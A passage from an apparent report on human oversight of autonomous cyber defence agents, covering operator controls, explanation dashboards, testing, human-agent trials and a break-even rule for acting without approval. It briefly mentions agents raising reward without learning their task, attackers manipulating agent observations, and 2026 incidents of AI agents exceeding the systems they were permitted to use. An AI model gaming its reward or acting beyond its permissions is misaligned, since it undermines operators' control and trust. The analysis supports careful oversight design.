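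Because all three policies exist before the mission, switching between them takes no further training, and testers can examine each one in advance. However, switching can only offer behaviour that somebody anticipated. A policy that takes over during an attack may also start from a network state that was rare in its training, because its own choices would not have led there. The blending method of Mujtaba and colleagues, which mixes the probabilities of two policies, allows finer adjustments but may produce mixtures that nobody has tested.

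Roke's next task was to have software choose the policy based on the mission's objectives, sensor readings and intelligence. ADSP built a similar component, which can pick a different agent at every step based on information about each one. Automatic selection saves the operator work but takes away a control they could understand. A crew might reasonably want the software to propose a switch to the light policy and wait for approval, because only the crew may know that they are about to need the communications system.

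### New rewards and expert rules

Changing the reward has no effect on a trained policy, because the reward is used only to set the weights during training. A new reward therefore requires more training, normally back in the simulator.

The effect of changing an agent's rewards can be hard to predict, even when the change is simple. If restoring a server carries a one-point penalty and saves one point for each step the attacker stays out, it raises the agent's score only when the attacker stays out for more than one step. With a three-point penalty, the attacker must stay out for more than three. That might satisfy an operator who wanted fewer pointless restorations, but the agent could also learn to leave an attacker on a server whenever it predicts a quick return. *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) notes that CAGE 2's rewards are never above zero,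 and treats altering them as a way to help an agent tell good actions from bad ones.

Developers can use operators' knowledge at this stage if they ask for it. In ARCD, BT worked with military cyber defence teams on rewards that reflect the health of a whole network. Faster simulators also make it practical to try more versions of a reward. *CybORG++* (Emerson, Bates and colleagues, 2024) describes a lightweight version of CAGE 2 that runs up to 1,000 times faster when many copies run in parallel.

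None of this helps during an attack. BAE Systems studied how easily an attacker could exploit ARCD-type agents, assuming that in many real settings a defender cannot learn once deployed. It found that the winning agent from the CAGE 2 competition was highly vulnerable to attackers who behaved differently from those in the contest. Training against a wider range of attackers made BAE's own agents harder to exploit. A crew that found a weakness during a mission would still have to rely on bans, switches and rules until developers supplied and tested a new policy.

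An expert rule is more flexible than a ban because it can depend on the situation. Under the rule "Do not isolate the navigation computer while the ship is moving, unless the backup is working", the agent can still isolate the computer in port. The rule can operate outside the policy and replace a bad choice with a better one, as the scripted supervisor did for Rice and colleagues' two defenders. Alternatively, the agent can use expert knowledge when choosing an action. Advai built an agent for ARCD that estimates how uncertain its knowledge of the network is and recommends actions to a person. Its last task in the programme included adding expert knowledge in real time, but the newsletter went out before that work had finished.

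Rules that make sense individually can together leave the agent unable to respond. Suppose one forbids isolating the navigation computer at sea, another forbids restoring it without a backup, and a third forbids removing any file from it without a technician present. At sea, with no backup and no technician, the agent could only monitor the computer. When an operator adds a rule, the software should check all the rules together and show any situation in which the agent could not respond.

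### A dashboard for asking why

An operator has to understand what went wrong before choosing among these adjustments. BMT and the company Mind Foundry spent five months on a demonstration dashboard that explains the actions of several defending agents, mainly for people who respond to cyber incidents. A step-by-step view shows the agents' actions on a network diagram as the attack unfolds, and a post-mortem view lets the user examine the whole episode afterwards. The researchers found that the two views need separate designs. This makes sense because a person in the middle of an attack has to decide whether to intervene, while a reviewer can look for a pattern over hundreds of steps.

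The team had expected to concentrate on why an agent acted. It found that users first needed to know what had happened, when, where and how, so the project grew considerably. Revell lists three methods for the "why":

- Scenario replay runs the episode again so that the user can see what led to an action.
- Reward decomposition splits the reward that the agent predicts into parts, such as six points for stopping an attack from spreading, less two for interrupting a service.
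- Shapley values divide the responsibility for an action among the policy's inputs.

To see how a Shapley value works, suppose the probability of isolating a machine is 0.1 when there is no sign of trouble, 0.5 with a malware alert alone, 0.2 with unusual traffic alone and 0.8 with both. Adding the alert first raises the probability by 0.4, and adding it after the traffic raises it by 0.6, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.5. The traffic raises the probability by 0.1 if added first and by 0.3 if added second, so its value is 0.2. The two values sum to 0.7, the total rise from 0.1 to 0.8. An input that makes isolation less likely, such as a scheduled backup, gets a negative value.

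Participants in BMT's evaluation could use the context on the dashboard to work out why agents had acted, but they struggled with negative values and wanted higher-level explanations. They responded better when the highlighted inputs matched their own ideas of what should matter. The explanations mattered most to them when they disagreed with an agent. The public accounts do not report how many people took part or whether the dashboard helped them judge the agents' actions more accurately. The preference for familiar reasons may also be a weakness, because an agent can take a wrong action based on inputs that look sensible. Revell warns that evaluators must separate the quality of an explanation from the quality of the action it explains.

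Reward decomposition is the most directly useful of the three for correcting an agent. If it shows that the agent predicts a loss of only two points for interrupting communications, and the crew thinks that is far too low, developers know which reward to change. A list of Shapley values shows which inputs influenced the agent but doesn't suggest how to correct it.

Cambridge Consultants instead trained a second neural network to describe what the first was responding to. It was designed to identify, for example, a suspected denial-of-service attack, which floods a system with traffic, and to cite very high traffic on a particular link as evidence. The team reported no loss of performance in the agent. The second network provides the level of explanation that BMT's participants wanted, though its descriptions of the first could be wrong. Operators also still cannot correct the agent in words.

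### Testing the agent before and after a change

QinetiQ developed a six-phase process for testing defence agents, with repeated cycles of evaluation and improvement. It tried the process on agents trained by ADSP, BMT and Frazer-Nash, so the evaluators had not built the agents themselves. The agents first ran in a simulator called PrimAITE, and the best one then moved to PalisAIDE, a more realistic network of virtual machines. Both environments represented a military communications network with two types of attacker, a range of users and four mission objectives.

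QinetiQ scored the agents on how far they allowed the mission to succeed, and not on their training reward. It compared the network with and without an attack, and with and without the agent. The condition with an agent and no attack matters because an agent can disrupt a mission by responding to false alarms. QinetiQ's public summary gives no scores, but invented ones show how to read the comparison:

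| Share of mission objectives met | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| No agent | 95% | 60% |
| With the agent | 90% | 85% |

The agent recovers 25 of the 35 points lost to an attack, but loses five points when there is no attack. If a fraction $q$ of missions are attacked, the agent is worth having when $25q > 5(1-q)$, which means more than one mission in six. If attacks are rarer, a commander might have the agent recommend actions and let it act autonomously only when the threat is high.

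The evaluation revealed differences in how the two environments were configured, and suggested that more varied training could make agents more robust. Every adjustment by an operator raises the same issue, since an agent that is forbidden to use isolation is in effect a different agent. Testers should therefore run the agent under the bans, rules and modes that the console will offer, and the console could show the results beside each setting.

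### Tools for the people who build agents

Decision Lab, another ARCD supplier, built a tool that identified agents whose average reward was improving during training although they were not learning to complete their task. Developers therefore need to see an agent's behaviour as well as its reward.

*CybORGView*, by Tholl, El Mezouar and Al Mallah, presents an interface for this purpose. It works with agents trained in CybORG, the simulator on which CAGE 2 runs, and has no apparent connection with ARCD. The display covers all rounds of training and shows how often an agent chooses each action, what the attacker does, and whether the policy has stabilised. A developer might see that 40% of an agent's actions restore machines and that the share is still rising, then change the reward and retrain the agent. Emerson and colleagues likewise added debugging aids to their version of the simulator.

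Patterns across thousands of simulated attacks are little help to an operator on duty, such as a crew member whose agent is about to restore the ship's navigation computer. That person needs to see the agent's next action, the evidence for it and its likely effect on the ship, and needs a control that works before the action starts. CybORGView's users, by contrast, can let the agent fail because they can learn from failures in a simulator.

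BMT's dashboard comes closer to an operator's interface, but its makers found that the explanations were also invaluable to developers for debugging. The same explanation can serve both groups if each has a suitable way to respond. A developer who sees that the agent undervalues communications can change the reward and retrain it overnight. The crew needs a button to block the next restoration and a way to send the episode to the developer.

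## Experiments that paired people with cyber defence agents

The public accounts of the UK programme do not show whether its consoles helped anyone defend a network. To find out, researchers have to give an agent to some people but not others and compare the results. Few have done this, and most of their agents gave advice or information that people could not correct.

### Six teams and a power grid

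In November 2022, six teams took part in a trial at Cyber Coalition, NATO's yearly cyber defence exercise in Estonia. Each had to set up and run the computer systems and power grid of an imaginary military base. According to Argonne National Laboratory, the US research centre that built the agent on trial, the teams worked remotely from several countries and had not seen the networks before. They had to keep a list of services running and respond to the organisers' requests while attacking one another. If a team's power went down for more than ten minutes, critical systems could go offline.

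*Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise* (Blakely, Billings and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which three randomly chosen teams received a prototype Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent (AICA). The agent collected data, linked attack patterns, network traffic and target machines in a map called a knowledge graph, and advised the team on what to do next. The researchers judged its contribution by total system uptime and the teams' own reports.

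All six teams kept their grids online, so the agent did not determine whether a grid survived. Total uptime could still have differed, but six teams are too few to show much. There are 20 ways to choose three teams from six, so if the agent were useless, the three teams that had it would still take the top three places one time in 20. Even that ranking, the best possible for the agent, would be only moderate evidence that it helped. With 12 teams split evenly, the teams with the agent would take the top six places by chance one time in 924.

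Because the teams attack one another, any difference in uptime is harder to interpret. Suppose the agent adds two points to its own team's uptime and frees people to attack, which lowers each opponent's uptime by half a point. If three of the six teams have the agent, each of them gains two points and loses one to the other two, while each team without it loses one and a half. The gap is 2.5 points, although the agent's protection added only two. If all six teams had the agent, each team's uptime would be half a point lower than if none did.

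The teams' own reports are a separate kind of evidence. People who know they have a new agent may judge their work differently, and a favourable report does not show that the agent's advice was right.

Argonne describes the agent giving advice to the team, but describes no control for sending a correction back. The team could presumably ignore the advice, but that would not tell the agent what was wrong with it. Blakely and colleagues concluded that the prototype's automated responses and its interactions with operators needed more development.

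The knowledge graph would be a natural place for teams to correct the agent. If the graph wrongly linked a maintenance connection to an attack, a team could delete the link, which could change any later advice that relied on it. But these teams would have had little to teach the agent at first, because the network was new to them too. An exercise on an unfamiliar network leaves out the kind of local knowledge that resolved the tunnel alerts at the university.

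### Partners that learn from remembered cases

Cleotilde Gonzalez directs the Dynamic Decision Making Laboratory (DDMLab) at Carnegie Mellon University, which builds agents meant to make decisions as people do. The agents are based on instance-based learning theory, according to which people recall what happened in similar situations and choose the action with the best remembered results. Recent and frequent experiences have the most influence.

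The laboratory first compared such an agent with people in *Turing-like Experiment in a Cyber Defense Game* (2024). The agent and the human participants separately defended the same simulated network, adapted from the CAGE scenarios, so the participants had no partner to correct. The agent's decisions against two kinds of attacker resembled those of the people. This resemblance is weak evidence that the agent would make a good partner, because an agent that decides like a person may share that person's mistakes and fail to catch them.

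In *Experimental evaluation of cognitive agents for collaboration in human-autonomy cyber defense teams* (2025), Yinuo Du, Gonzalez and three colleagues studied teamwork by having people defend a simulated network with different kinds of agents as partners. The study is part of DDMLab's longer effort to build cybersecurity teams of people and agents, described in the lab's *Year in Review 2024* (2025).

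Experiments that pair people with different kinds of partner can show which kind makes the better team. They can show whether the person adds anything only if the agent also defends the network alone, since people and AI together often do worse than the better of the two working alone. Trust ratings don't measure how well a team defends the network, because a person may trust a partner for being predictable even if a less predictable one would protect more machines.

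Instance-based learning also affects how long a correction lasts. In a simplified version that ignores chance and differences between situations, the agent values an action at

$$V = \frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{t_i}}$$

where $x_i$ is the result of one remembered use of the action and $t_i$ is how many steps ago it happened. Suppose isolating a server earned 10 points on two occasions, 4 and 16 steps ago. One step ago the agent isolated it again, and the operator objected, which the software recorded as −10. The weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 1, so the action's value is (5 + 2.5 − 10)/1.75, or about −1.4. The agent will now prefer any action with a value above that.

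Fifteen steps later, if the agent has not isolated the server again, the objection is 16 steps old and the earlier successes are 19 and 31 steps old. The value has risen to about +2.4, and the agent may go back to isolating the server even though nobody has withdrawn the objection. Microsoft's stored lessons, by contrast, stay in force until an administrator rejects them. For this kind of agent to remember a correction, the operator would have to repeat it or the designer would have to store it separately from ordinary experience.

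Another experiment from the laboratory gave people direct control over their partner, but in a collaborative game rather than in cyber defence. It used Behavior Shaping, a method Chase McDonald developed that lets a person influence how a reinforcement-learning agent behaves. DDMLab reports that people who used it valued both control over the agent and predictability. These preferences don't show whether control would help people stop an attack.

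An agent can also learn from a person without explicit correction. In work by Roderick Seow at the same laboratory, how well an agent coordinated with a person depended on how accurately it predicted that person's actions. A cyber agent that could predict which server its operator was about to protect could protect a different one. The operator would then influence the agent with every action, perhaps without knowing it.

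Most of this research does not involve working security analysts. According to DDMLab's *Research Programs*, the laboratory relies largely on simplified test environments and people with varying experience of security because experiments with analysts are so hard to arrange. Studies of such participants can show how people react to a partner in a game, but not what experienced analysts would add from their knowledge of a real network or how well they would spot a plausible mistake.

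### An agent that watches its operator

Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, describes a programme at the Université Bretagne Sud in France on agents that adapt to the state of the person using them. The programme combines physiological measurements with behaviour to estimate a person's mental workload, so that a machine can detect when the person is in difficulty and change how much help it gives. The machine can do this as a member of the team or as a coach that monitors the people in it.

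Rauffet tested the workload measures on a simulated surveillance task and studied how different kinds of assistance affected people's state and performance. He also analysed the dialogue between two fighter pilots as a step towards a coaching system. His industrial partners were mostly in transport and manufacturing. The programme's link to cyber defence is a doctoral project, planned for 2021 to 2024, on adapting training to operators' physiological data. No results from that project have been found, nor has any trial at Vannes that paired people with an agent defending a network.

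A rise in an operator's measured workload is feedback if it changes what the agent does, even though the operator isn't deliberately telling the agent anything. But it carries very little information. An analyst's workload might rise because a real attack is under way, because the agent keeps raising false alarms, or because the analyst is carefully checking a doubtful verdict. A real attack might justify more help from the agent, but in the other two cases, giving the agent more of the work could make matters worse.

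The measurement would also have to be very accurate. Suppose an analyst is overloaded for 5% of a shift, and a sensor detects 80% of those minutes but raises a false alarm in 10% of the rest. Over 1,000 minutes, it reports overload correctly in 40 and wrongly in 95. If the agent takes over some of the analyst's work at each report, about 70% of the changes happen when the analyst is not overloaded. The interface could instead offer help that the analyst can decline, and the agent could also learn from the analyst's deliberate answer.

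### Forecasts of the attacker's next move

A more recent experiment, *Bounded Reasoning* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, 2026), tested whether information from a program helps people defend a network. The researchers used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for online tasks, to recruit 83 people who worked in software and IT services. The 80 who finished each played 40 rounds on a simulated cloud network with six nodes that held different amounts of data. In every round, the participant chose one node to defend while a reinforcement-learning attacker chose one to attack. The attacker succeeded only if it chose a different node.

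All participants saw a table of payoffs and, after each round, the attacker's choice and the reward. Half also saw forecasts, shown as probabilities on the connections between nodes. The software calculated these from a model of the attacker and estimates of how easily the attacker could exploit each connection, but it did not recommend which node to defend. If a forecast gave a 50% chance of losing a node with 4 units of data and a 30% chance of losing one with 9, the expected losses would be 2.0 and 2.7 units. The participant should then defend the second node, even though the first is more likely to be lost, provided that defending either takes the same resources.

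| Measure | Without forecasts | With forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 40 | 40 |
| Average share of data protected | 85.3% | 85.9% |
| Median time for all 40 rounds | 342 seconds | 255 seconds |
| Defended the same node again after a success | 27% | 36% |
| Defended the same node again after a failure | 8% | 13% |

The difference in protection was 0.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to +1.9, so the forecasts brought no reliable gain. The scoring left little room for a gain, because at most one node could fall in each round and most of the data was safe whatever the participant did. Even a defender who chose at random, against an attacker who did the same, would protect an average of $1 - \tfrac{1}{6}\times\tfrac{5}{6}$, or 86%, of the data. The attacker learned as it went along, so the participants may have played much better than random, but the score would hardly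 reflect this.

Participants also chose which version of the game to join, so the two groups may have differed from the start. With 40 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.63 standard deviations or more.

The experiment did not measure trust or workload. The shorter times could mean that the forecasts made the decision easier, or that people followed them without much thought. Aref and colleagues suggest testing this by showing some inaccurate forecasts, which would reduce protection among people who were simply following them.

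Two programs played the same game without a person, one of them using the same kind of forecasts. They did better than the people in rounds 11 to 20 and worse in the last ten, though the gaps were small compared with the variation within each group. This is weak support for keeping a person in charge, because each program had to learn the game during its 40 rounds and began by choosing at random 90% of the time.

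Participants could not instruct the software. The attack model updated its estimates every five rounds using only the attacker's actions, so a participant who noticed that the attacker always returned to the same node could not add that to the forecast. The experiment's clearest result was that participants tended to stay with a node after a success and leave it after a failure. An agent designed to anticipate this habit could cover the node its partner was about to leave, but an attacker aware of the habit could also target that node.

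### Language models as partners

None of these experiments tested a language model as a partner in defending a network, even though Aref and colleagues published theirs as recently as October 2026. There appears to be no published controlled trial in which people defended a network with a language-model agent they could correct. Bono's trial with 167 analysts comes closest, but its participants judged emails and could not teach the agent.

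The wording of a cyber defence agent's output needs testing. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defenses*, people used an AI triage tool in a simulated SOC. The phrasing of the tool's explanations and how often it gave high-confidence alerts affected whether people relied on it too much or remained sceptical. A language model can phrase the same verdict in many ways, so researchers who let the phrasing vary could mistake a more persuasive agent for a more accurate one.

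DDMLab has also combined a language model with an instance-based learning model to teach people to recognise phishing, and reports that the combination improved learning on emails that were hard to classify. A SOC might also want its operators to learn from a machine's feedback, but this work doesn't show whether a person can improve the agent.

A trial of that question would need at least three groups of people: one defending the network alone, one working with an agent that ignores corrections, and one working with an agent that learns from them. The agents would also have to defend the network without anyone's help. Aref and colleagues estimate that detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations takes about 175 people per group, so three groups would need about 525 people, more than three times as many as Bono's trial.

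Having each person work under more than one condition would reduce that number. If people's scores under two conditions had a correlation of 0.5, about 90 people would be enough to detect the same difference. Experimenters would have to randomise the order of the conditions, because people would get better at the task with practice. They would also have to erase what the agent had learned from each participant before the next one began, so that earlier participants' corrections didn't affect later participants' results.

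## When an agent should act without waiting for a person

No one has yet run a trial large enough to show whether human approval helps, but organisations still have to decide which of an agent's actions need it. The main argument for letting an agent act without approval is speed. *The Path to Autonomous Cyberdefense* (2025) proposes agents that automate critical steps of defence because attackers will use AI to automate their own work, but those agents would still assist human defenders. Kott (2023) goes further in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, arguing that people should not intervene directly while an agent is fighting an attack. He describes the NATO-derived agent AICA, and three teams used a prototype of it at Cyber Coalition.

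### The argument from speed

Kott's reasoning comes down to five premises:

1. Some attacks do serious harm before a person can respond. If a criminal takes control of a moving car, the defence may have only seconds.
2. Often nobody is there to respond. Security experts are scarce, a self-driving vehicle has none on board, and malware can cut or fake its link to a remote centre.
3. Anyone who is available lacks an accurate picture, because there is too much data and events are too brief for a person to follow.
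4. A person who intervenes without that picture is more likely to make the outcome worse than better.
5. The agent's mistakes do less harm than the attack would do if the agent waited.

If all five hold, the agent should act without approval. Kott does not claim that the last one always holds. He accepts that the agent could disable important software or delete data, and he leaves users to judge whether the benefits outweigh that risk.

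The premise about speed holds only for some attacks. Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Cyber Defence*, agree that an agent loses its speed advantage if it has to wait for approval at every step. But experts they interviewed pointed out that even machines need time to copy large files, and that automated attackers may work slowly to avoid detection. Lohn and colleagues also describe HermeticWiper, a program that Russia used to make Ukrainian computers unusable just before the 2022 invasion. Within hours, engineers published ways to recognise it, yet it was still disabling computers at least a month later. Waiting for someone to approve a block could explain only a small part of that month.

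The assumption that no person is available fits a drone or a vehicle much better than a SOC with analysts on duty. Kott assumes a single platform on which malware has disabled or faked communications. When the link works, he wants the agent and a remote centre to share the defence, with a clear protocol for handing over responsibility. The protocol needs care, because if the agent gains extra authority whenever the link fails, attackers can trigger that authority by breaking the link.

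Kott supports the claim that intervention does harm by comparing the agent to a self-driving car. A pedestrian steps into the road, and the passenger, who has driven little since buying the car, must either grab the wheel or let the car brake. The passenger should probably let it brake. Kott thinks a person would do even worse in cyber defence, since driving was at least designed for people.

The comparison is a good argument against a person taking over halfway through a fast response, and research on loss of skill supports it, but it is a weaker argument against asking someone beforehand. An analyst who vetoes the isolation of a payroll server does not have to take control of the response and may only need to know that salaries are due tonight. Kott offers no experiment comparing agents with and without such a veto.

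His own proposal leaves people a good deal of control. Before the agent goes into service, they set its goals, choose its training examples and test it. While it is running, a supervisor can change its goals and constraints or give it new examples. Operators would therefore correct the agent's instructions, training and authority, but not its current action.

### What can go wrong without a person

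An agent may see every connection to a machine and still not know what the machine is for. Yaich, Balondrade and colleagues, in *Symbiotic Human–AI Collaboration For Augmented Cybersecurity Operations*, point out that people have a similar problem. Security staff know the technical signs of an attack, while the staff who run a plant know what will happen if a controller goes offline. Adding one analyst to the loop may therefore not supply the missing fact.

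Yaich and colleagues sorted 29 SOC functions by the kind of thinking, attention and coordination they require. The functions best suited to automation need quick thinking, little attention and only one person, and very few met all three conditions. Carrying out a security action was a strong candidate for automation, but choosing among possible remedies was not. Their conceptual framework suggests where people's knowledge might matter, but it doesn't measure how often that knowledge changes a decision.

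Some wrong actions can also do a lot of damage. Lohn and colleagues give the example of an agent whose goal is to keep malware off all systems and which turns them all off to achieve it. A real agent would have a better goal, but it might still wipe a computer that held the only copy of someone's work. ISACA's *Autonomous Red vs Blue Teaming* warns that automated attack and defence systems without human oversight can accidentally disrupt services.

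Attackers can cause such disruption on purpose. Lohn and colleagues note that skilful attackers can manipulate what an AI system observes to make it reach the wrong decision they want. If an agent isolates infected servers by itself, an attacker can take a server offline by making it look infected. The same forged evidence might fool a human reviewer, so the delay for review helps most if someone uses it to check a second source.

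Accountability is another reason to involve a person, though approval does not guarantee it. An analyst who approves 60 proposals an hour has a minute for each, so the person recorded as responsible may have checked very little. It can make more sense to hold a manager responsible for the rule that allowed the agent to act. Lohn and colleagues want agents to log their decisions and reasons so that reviewers can later check whether an action was lawful and proportionate, even if it happened too fast for anyone to follow. They also observe that human defenders rarely have full authority to act without approval, so requiring an agent to get approval is not a special burden.

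### What the evidence supports

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* concludes that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous AI decisions in security-critical work. Of the survey's 87 core studies, 55 describe systems that get no human feedback while they screen alerts. Yet only nine of the 87 used real SOC alerts or an operational deployment. Of the rest, 65 used public benchmarks or detailed simulations, and 13 had only limited or simplified evidence. Only one study tested its system in more than one environment, and few tested against an attacker who adapts.

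These gaps matter because a benchmark does not change. An agent that does well on last year's recorded attacks may fail when a company changes its software or an attacker learns what the agent ignores.

However, this conclusion reflects a lack of evidence and does not show that agents make worse decisions than people. Human review has not passed a comparable test either, and the analysts in Bono's trial missed many of the agent's errors. The survey's search ended in April 2026, so newer models may be more accurate than those it covers, but higher accuracy alone would not supply the missing evidence from working networks. The survey deals with software that screens alerts, so it offers even less evidence about agents that disconnect machines or delete files.

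An organisation that waits for this evidence before allowing any autonomy may wait a long time, and delay also does harm. It can start with actions whose mistakes do little harm and collect evidence on its own network. To choose these actions, it has to compare the harm a mistake would do with the harm of waiting.

### A break-even rule

Suppose an agent flags a server as controlled by an attacker and proposes to isolate it. Let $p$ be the chance that the attack is real, $d$ the damage the attack does per minute, $t$ the minutes until a reviewer decides, and $w$ the cost of the reviewer's time. Let $C$ be the cost of isolating the server by mistake, and $q$ the share of mistaken isolations that the reviewer stops.

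If the agent acts alone, it does harm only when there is no attack, so the expected cost is

$$(1-p)\,C$$

If it waits, a real attack continues for $t$ minutes, the organisation pays for the review, and the reviewer still lets some wrong isolations through:

$$pdt + w + (1-q)(1-p)\,C$$

Acting alone is therefore cheaper when

$$pdt + w > q(1-p)\,C$$

The left side is the harm that waiting causes, and the right side is the harm that the review prevents. The table gives the largest value of $C$ at which the agent should act alone. The figures are illustrative, and each row after the first changes only one number.

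| Case | Threshold for $C$ |
|---|---|
| $p$ = 0.9, $d$ = \$500, $t$ = 15, $w$ = \$10, $q$ = 0.8 | \$84,500 |
| Reviewers stop only 30% of wrong actions | About \$225,000 |
| The attack is real only half the time | \$9,400 |
| The attack does \$5 of damage a minute | About \$970 |
| Nobody can review the action for eight hours | About \$2.7 million |

In the first case, waiting costs an average of 0.9 × \$500 × 15 + \$10 = \$6,760. The reviewer prevents 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% of $C$, so waiting breaks even when $C$ is \$84,500.

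The threshold rises when reviewers are poor, because there is less reason to wait for a check that catches few errors. Even 80% may be optimistic, since analysts in Bono's trial rejected fewer than half of the agent's false alarms. But an organisation with poor reviewers could keep them and give them better evidence or more time, which would lower the threshold again.

The rule favours human approval too much because it leaves out the loss when a reviewer wrongly refuses a right action. If reviewers refuse a share $r$ of right actions, and each refusal leads to a further loss $L$, waiting costs an extra $prL$. With $r$ at 12%, about the rate in Bono's trial, and $L$ at \$50,000, the extra cost is \$5,400 and the first threshold rises to \$152,000.

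Assuming a constant rate of damage is another simplification. A program that wipes a disk may do all its harm in the first minute, while a thief copying a large archive may do most of it at the end. In such cases $dt$ should be replaced by the harm that an immediate response would prevent, which can be close to zero if the disk has already been wiped.

The agent's stated confidence is not a safe value for $p$ either, unless reviewed cases of the same type confirm it. If the agent reports 90% confidence but is right only half the time, the threshold should be \$9,400, not \$84,500.

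### Acting first and reviewing afterwards

An agent can also isolate the server immediately and have an analyst review the decision, ready to reverse it. Suppose a wrong isolation costs $c$ for each minute it lasts, and the reviewer catches the same share of mistakes after the same delay. Acting first is cheaper than waiting for approval when

$$q(1-p)\,c < pd$$

This version leaves out the cost and delay of the review because both options include the cost, and a longer delay increases the harm from either the attack or the wrong isolation. With the figures from the first row of the table, acting first is cheaper as long as a wrong isolation costs less than \$5,625 a minute.

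The later review is still worth having. Suppose a wrong isolation costs \$1,000 a minute, and \$100,000 in total if nobody reverses it. A reviewer who reverses it after 15 minutes saves \$85,000. Since 10% of the isolations are wrong and the reviewer catches 80% of those, a \$10 review saves an average of \$6,800 per isolation.

Letting an agent act first and having a person review the action later works only if reversing the action undoes the harm. Reconnecting an isolated server does not pay the salaries it failed to send while disconnected. Wiping a disk that has no backup does all its harm at once, and a later review cannot undo it.

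### Setting authority by type of action

These calculations give different results for different actions, so an organisation should authorise an agent action by action rather than grant it general authority. Lohn and colleagues suggest that autonomy could depend on how complex an action is and how much harm an error would do. At the 2017 NATO workshop, Kott and colleagues described risk in terms of impact (the harm a system can do) and reach (how far that harm can extend).

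The workshop also produced a scheme for agents that cannot always contact their operators. The lowest level consists of reflexes that the operator cannot override. The next level consists of prepared routines with a default, which the operator can override when the link allows. Some actions require the agent to wait for outside information. If the agent cannot handle a task at all, it passes the task to a person or another agent. The scheme lets operators know before a mission which actions they will be unable to stop.

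The next table applies similar ideas to a company or university network. The settings are examples, and another organisation might reasonably choose differently.

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Who suffers from a mistake | Suitable authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the network logs | Nothing to undo | Usually nobody | Act alone, with occasional audits |
| Isolate a student's laptop | Yes, within minutes | One student | Act first, then review |
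| Block an outside address for everyone | Yes | Anyone who needs that address | Act first, for one hour |
| Isolate the payroll server | Only partly, if payments are due | All employees | Ask first, except in an emergency agreed beforehand |
| Wipe a server | Only from a backup | Everyone who uses the server | Always ask first |

A time limit can apply to an action or to the permission for it. If a block lapses after an hour unless an analyst extends it, an unnoticed mistake causes only an hour of disruption. The lapse would also let a real attacker back in, so the interface has to warn an analyst before the block ends. Permission to isolate laptops might expire every three months, so that someone has to review the agent's record and any changes to the network before renewing it. Lohn and colleagues ask whether agents should get more autonomy in exceptional circumstances. If they do, the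 extra permission should end automatically, since people may forget to withdraw it after the emergency.

Limits on scope protect against repeated mistakes. If each wrong isolation costs \$20,000, the agent may be justified in isolating any one server without asking. But an attacker who makes 50 servers look infected could then cause \$1 million of damage, even though each isolation passes the break-even rule. Requiring the agent to ask after three isolations reduces the loss to \$60,000. A faulty software update could trigger the same mistakes without an attacker.

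Software outside the agent should enforce these limits, because an agent may ignore or misread a written instruction. This is a practical concern, since in several incidents in 2026 AI agents went beyond the systems they had permission to use. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening* likewise recommends boundaries that the system enforces, along with audit logs that nobody can alter. An audit is most useful if the organisation has decided in advance how many wrong actions it will allow before it withdraws the agent's permission. Otherwise, managers who depend on the agent may excuse each mistake.

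### Autonomous work that people can check before using it

An agent can work autonomously for a long period without spending that period making unsupervised changes to a live network. In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, seven systems looked for security flaws in open-source software and wrote patches for them. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK* that the systems ran for around 143 hours without human help. Each team had \$85,000 of cloud computing and \$50,000 of credit for language models. The scored part of the contest contained 63 flaws known to the organisers, who had created most of them.

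*PatchIsland* (2026) reports that the competing teams could not interact with their systems after deploying them. The organisers had to check the patches by hand after the competition, because a patch can block the known attack and pass the software's tests but still be wrong.

The systems had full autonomy to produce patches, but a patch changes nothing for users until someone installs it. A wrong patch mainly wastes the time of the person who checks it. Zhang and colleagues explain that the scoring gave three to six points for a correct patch and one or two for an input that proved a flaw existed, because a patch saves developers more work. Submissions lost value over time, falling to half at the deadline.

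The penalty for inaccuracy was mild. A system that was right 50% of the time on a project lost about 6% of its points for that project, and one that was right 40% of the time lost about 13%. These figures match the formula

$$\text{share of points kept} = 1-(1-a)^4$$

where $a$ is the system's accuracy. That is a sensible way to encourage attempts when mistakes are cheap. It would be a terrible way to score an agent that isolates servers, because half of its isolations could be wrong and it would still keep 94% of its points. The organisers were much stricter about reports that grouped related findings together. A wrong grouping could cost up to seven points, since it wastes the most developer time.

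A company could divide the work in a similar way. An agent could find flaws, then write and test patches overnight, and an engineer could decide in the morning which patches to install. If attackers were already using one of the flaws, the break-even rule might favour installing that patch at once, as long as the company could quickly restore the old version.

### An army board and a divided conference

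US Army Cyber Command decides task by task whether an agent may work without supervision. Its head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, described the process at a conference in Washington in October 2026. Staff watch agents perform routine tasks, and a governance board then makes the decision, Ceder reported in *Military Times*. Eubank said that for now all the work had a human in the loop. Each team of agents also checked in with a human team every day. A daily check-in alone would not put a human in the loop in the strict sense, because an agent could act many times between check-ins.

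Eubank also said that an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. That speed would be a poor reason to remove the reviewer, because the work would still be finished in nine days if someone spent a week checking it. The argument from speed applies to attacks in which minutes matter, but most analysis is not that urgent. Ceder's article does not give the board's criteria or the agents' error rate.

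Security executives disagree about how soon to remove human approval. IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* (2026) reports their views from the RSAC security conference in March 2026. Francis deSouza, who runs security products at Google Cloud, said that having a human in the loop was too slow for many defences against attacks by AI agents. Emma Smith, Vodafone's head of security, thought that having one would not work in the long term for large-scale operations. Shaun Khalfan of PayPal said his company already did without one in some high-confidence cases.

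Others were more cautious. Erez Yalon of Checkmarx thought many organisations were not mature enough to hand their security to AI. David Boda of Nationwide Building Society would not let an agent lead his defences today, but saw it as his job to make that possible, because criminals will use the technology too.

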